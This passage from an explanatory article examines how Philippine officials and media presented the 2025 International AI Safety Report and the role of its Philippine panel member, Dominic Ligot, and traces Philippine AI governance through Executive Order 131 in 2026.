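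He defined "data poverty" as a condition in which people cannot access or use data that could change their lives. The problem could affect systems like AEDES, his company's dengue prediction system, which grew out of an idea to combine search trends with climate data and satellite images. Such a system could miss an outbreak in a town where few people are online, because the outbreak would produce few searches. This concern resembles his point about positionality, since in both cases decisions go wrong because some people are left out.

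Ligot compared AI to fire, which "can cook your dinner or burn down your house". He called for "fire exits", meaning safety protocols, clear guidelines and human oversight. The comparison fits his December column better than his February remark, because the law generally requires building owners to provide fire exits. Asked what kept him up at night, he named both AI misuse and government overregulation that kills innovation.

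### Loss of control and other extreme risks

Ligot has made no known public statements about the panel's discussions or his comments on its drafts. He also has no known public statements on whether humans could lose control of advanced AI or on the use of AI to make biological weapons, both of which the 2025 report covers.

In the Inquirer column, which he signed as the panel's Philippine representative, Ligot said that training with human feedback and monitoring for changes in a model's behaviour are essential to keeping AI aligned with human values. He did not discuss what might happen if these methods failed. In December 2025 he wanted the cybercrime law to cover "malicious autonomous systems" as a new means of committing fraud, identity theft and other existing crimes.

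In *Behind the Scenes of AI Regulation*, Ligot (2026) described the long meetings and careful reading involved in work on Philippine rules. The risks he named were job losses, systems that don't understand local language and people being left behind. He wrote these columns for general and business readers in the Philippines, and they don't show what he thinks about extreme risks or what he told the panel about them.

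## How the report was presented and used in the Philippines

In a July 2025 notice, the UK government asked panel members to promote the findings in their own countries. The Philippine seat was vacant at the time, so Ligot may never have received it as an instruction. Promoting the findings still mattered, because the report makes no recommendations and someone in each country has to explain what its evidence means for local decisions.

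Before the full report was published, Ligot was the main speaker at DICT's first policy conference on AI safety, probably in 2024. The department introduced him there as the country's member of the panel, and reported that he spoke about the state of AI in the Philippines.

Two Philippine accounts of the 2025 report, both published in February 2025 after its release, have little in common. One appeared in a national newspaper, and the other, written as a press release, appeared on Batapa-Sigue's website.

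### The newspaper's version

Icamina's *AI risks include child porn, existential threats* covered the report in the Philippine Star on 18 February, almost three weeks after the report was published. The article uses the interim report's title, but its mention of 96 experts shows that it is about the 2025 edition.

Despite the headline, the article opens with cybercrime, scams, intimate images made without consent, terrorism and biological threats. Child sexual abuse material comes later, among the "well-documented harms". The 2025 report also treats scams, non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material as established harms, but it includes biased outputs, unreliable systems and privacy violations in the same group, which Icamina left out.

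The other half of the headline is harder to justify. The word "existential" appears nowhere in the article, and an editor may have added it. The closest match in the 2025 report is its section on loss of control. According to that section, some experts take outcomes as severe as human extinction seriously, while others find loss of control implausible. The headline puts this disputed possibility beside a crime that police already investigate, as if the evidence for the two were similar. Readers would have found no explanation of the phrase in the article, and might have assumed that it meant biological weapons.

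Icamina's article barely covers scientific disagreement, though it mentions that the risks remain poorly understood. A sentence near the end begins "Despite these uncertainties", but the paragraph before it lists known harms, perhaps because an editor cut a passage in between.

Icamina names Ligot as a panel member and gives his profession and company, but does not quote him or explain that panel members advise on the text rather than write it. The article also omits the report's coverage of jobs and the research divide, two of the three subjects the Philippines is said to have raised.

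### The department's version

The DICT release gives a broader picture of the risks. The table compares both accounts with the subjects of the report's risk sections.

| Subject in the 2025 report | Newspaper article | DICT release |
|---|---|---|
| Fake content that harms individuals | Yes, in most detail | No |
| Manipulation of public opinion | No | Yes, as disinformation |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes |
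| Biological and chemical attacks | Biological only | Biological only |
| Unreliable systems | No | Yes |
| Bias | No | Yes |
| Loss of control | "Existential threats", headline only | Yes |
| Jobs | No | Yes |
| Research divide | No | No |
| Market concentration | No | No |
| Environment | No | Yes |
| Privacy | No | Yes |
| Copyright | No | No |

The release omits the research divide, which is odd even for a short article, because another post on the same website that month described the divide as a focus of the Philippine contribution. That post, which SAMENA Trends reprinted, lists all thirteen subjects.

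More seriously, the release's writer adds policy recommendations to the report, which contains none because its rules exclude them. The writer claims that the report "calls for stronger governance frameworks", transparency from developers and international cooperation on safety standards.

The release presents one possible conclusion from the 2025 report as if the scientists had reached it together. This mistake is easy to make. The report says, for example, that companies often share little about their systems before making them public, which makes it harder for others to help manage the risks. It also gives the companies' reasons for secrecy, which include safety as well as commercial interest, and leaves governments to weigh them. A reader who focused on the first point could reasonably conclude that governments should require more disclosure.

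A Philippine legislator can oppose a disclosure rule by arguing about its costs, but opposing it is harder when "96 AI experts across 30 countries" supposedly asked for it.

The release also claims that DICT's EUREKA framework "aligns closely with the report's recommendations". EUREKA is a set of six headings for discussing AI policy:

- empowerment and education
- universal access
- responsible design and use
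- ethical innovation
- a knowledge-driven society
- agile governance

Batapa-Sigue has said that she introduced it in 2023. It therefore predates even the interim report and cannot have come from either edition.

The weaker claim that EUREKA addresses some of the risks in the report would have been accurate. For example, the release lists retraining workers as one of the framework's aims, and the report covers the danger to jobs. But the report found little evidence that retraining works. The release omits this finding, which would have been useful to a department planning to spend money on training.

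Ligot's quoted remarks do not correct any of this, since they are about how governments make policy, not what the report found. They also fit poorly with the ending, where the writer promises that the Philippines will push for "stronger global AI regulations", because Ligot had argued for a soft approach a few paragraphs earlier.

Batapa-Sigue herself was more careful. In her quoted statement, she mentioned no particular finding and said the report's release underscored the urgency of responsible AI governance, which is her own judgement and not a claim about the report's contents.

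### The report as a credential

DICT also used the report to support its own standing, claiming in a post about an international summit on AI standards that its role in the report "further solidifies" the country's position at the forefront of AI governance.

The department had a practical reason to stress this role. According to the post that SAMENA Trends reprinted, the department wanted the government to put AI governance under DICT instead of spreading it across several agencies. In an earlier passage of the same issue (SAMENA Trends, 2025), an official, presumably Batapa-Sigue, connects the two. The official cites DICT's part in the International AI Safety Report, its work on ASEAN's AI rules and a ministerial statement from Seoul as evidence of its leadership on AI policy.

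A department that follows international research closely is probably better prepared to make AI policy. But nominating an outside expert takes little of a department's staff time, and the expert's knowledge does not automatically reach its officials. No published account describes Ligot briefing DICT on the drafts or the finished report.

The reprinted post also credits Ligot with advocating "a balanced approach that maximizes AI's benefits while mitigating its dangers". In the same text, DICT's secretary, Ivan John Uy, similarly describes responsible AI as a balance between maximising its capabilities and ensuring its safety. Ligot may well agree, but the sentence about him is a paraphrase in the department's language, so it is weak evidence of what he told the panel.

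Both officials, the report's most visible supporters in the department, left within four months of its publication. Uy resigned in early March 2025, according to ABS-CBN's *DICT chief Ivan Uy resigns* (2025). Batapa-Sigue's resignation took effect on 25 May, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT undersecretary Batapa-Sigue resigns from post* (2025). No source connects their departures with the vacant Philippine seat on the panel.

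### Policy in 2025

No known Philippine policy document from 2025 or 2026 cites a finding from the report and bases a decision on it, which would be the clearest sign of use. For example, a rule on deepfakes might cite the evidence that warning labels often fail, and then require platforms to remove some fakes instead of only labelling them.

In April 2025 Fulcrum described the Philippines' AI governance as "stuck in neutral". At least six AI bills were waiting in committees of the House of Representatives, with little chance of passing before that Congress ended, and the government had not regulated AI through executive action either. The Department of Trade and Industry had issued an AI roadmap in 2021 and drafted a second edition in 2024, but these were mainly plans for developing an industry.

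To speed things up, DICT brought together 43 representatives of government, universities, business and international partners on 10 April to discuss a national AI governance policy. Batapa-Sigue then left her successors a timetable, with working groups by mid-2025, a draft framework soon after and trials of sector guidelines by the end of the year. On 20 May, five days before she left, President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. approved a national AI strategy, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Marcos Jr. approves national AI strategy*.

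In July 2025, after leaving DICT, Batapa-Sigue published her own proposal for an AI governance policy. It included a national system for assessing AI risks, a Digital Accountability Act and a council to issue technical standards. She traced the proposal to the Alan Turing Institute's workshop and named the AI principles of the OECD, UNESCO and ASEAN as norms to follow. She did not mention Ligot or the International AI Safety Report, although she had strongly promoted the report five months earlier.

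The proposal also shows why similar wording is poor evidence of influence. Its published text still contains a request to ChatGPT to expand a passage on international norms, followed by the chatbot's answer. If a phrase in that answer resembled one in the International AI Safety Report, the resemblance might come only from the common vocabulary of AI policy.

Batapa-Sigue mentioned the report and Ligot in a post that August summarising the country's AI work during her time in office. She wrote that his recognition as a contributor ensured the global discussion included Philippine perspectives. She also called the report "the first global scientific consensus on advanced AI risks", which overstates how far its contributors agreed.

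Although she is the report's strongest Philippine supporter, she lists it among her international activities, next to summits and ASEAN meetings, as something the country contributed to. A separate list of domestic work includes the April meeting and a new AI committee of the National Innovation Council, but she does not credit the report with any of that work or say that the country used it.

### Executive Order 131

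Progress was slow for another year. In June 2026 the Inquirer still described Philippine efforts as scattered across agencies with overlapping mandates. By then another department, the Department of Economy, Planning and Development, had taken the lead on a national framework. According to *Philippine AI governance framework set for rollout* (2026), undersecretary Rosemarie Edillon said the department had presented a draft to various groups for consultation and expected to finish in two months. In August the president's private-sector advisers recommended a national task force to speed up preparations for AI, according to Esguerra (2026) in *PSAC proposes AI task force as PBBM pushes future-ready workforce*.

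Marcos signed Executive Order 131 on 12 November 2026. The order adopted a national AI governance framework and created the National Artificial Intelligence Council, which reports directly to him. The framework covers ethics and principles, standards and assurance, a "risk-based policy toolkit", and enabling resources, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Marcos Jr. issues EO creating AI council* (2026).

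The Executive Secretary, who runs the president's office, chairs the council, and the economy and planning secretary is vice chair. DICT, which had based its case for leading AI governance partly on the International AI Safety Report, holds neither post.

News accounts differ slightly on the council's powers. Newsbytes.PH reports that the council will coordinate the framework's implementation, while Daguno-Bersamina (2026), in *Marcos creates national AI council, adopts governance framework*, writes that it will oversee implementation. Europa Press' *El presidente filipino ordena adoptar un marco nacional de la IA* (2026) includes both tasks. The difference could matter because a coordinator can ask the labour department to issue guidance on hiring software, while an overseer can also hold the department to account if it doesn't.

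Two days after the order was signed, the president's press officer, Claire Castro, said it aimed to make the use of AI responsible, safe and ethical, with enough protection to maintain public trust. She also wanted AI to leave Filipino hospitality intact, according to Docot (2026) in *Castro*. Europa Press linked the order to ASEAN's 2024 guide on AI governance.

Neither account mentions the International AI Safety Report or Ligot, but the order or its framework could still do so, since press coverage leaves out most of an order's text. The goal of "safe" AI and the "risk-based" toolkit do not show that the drafters used the report. The framework's first two areas resemble headings from the Turing Institute's workshop more closely than anything in the report, but this may be a coincidence, since principles, standards and assurance are common terms in AI policy.

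### A Filipino co-chair at the UN

In her August 2025 post, Batapa-Sigue also urged the government to nominate Filipino experts to the UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who co-founded the news site Rappler and received the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, has co-chaired the 40-member panel with Bengio since 2026. The UN's *Panel Members* lists both as co-chairs. No source links Ressa's selection to Batapa-Sigue's advice.

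The UN panel is separate from the International AI Safety Report. The panel's members serve in a personal capacity and are responsible for its assessments. Ressa and Bengio lead the panel jointly, whereas Ligot, as a government nominee, could only advise Bengio on the report.
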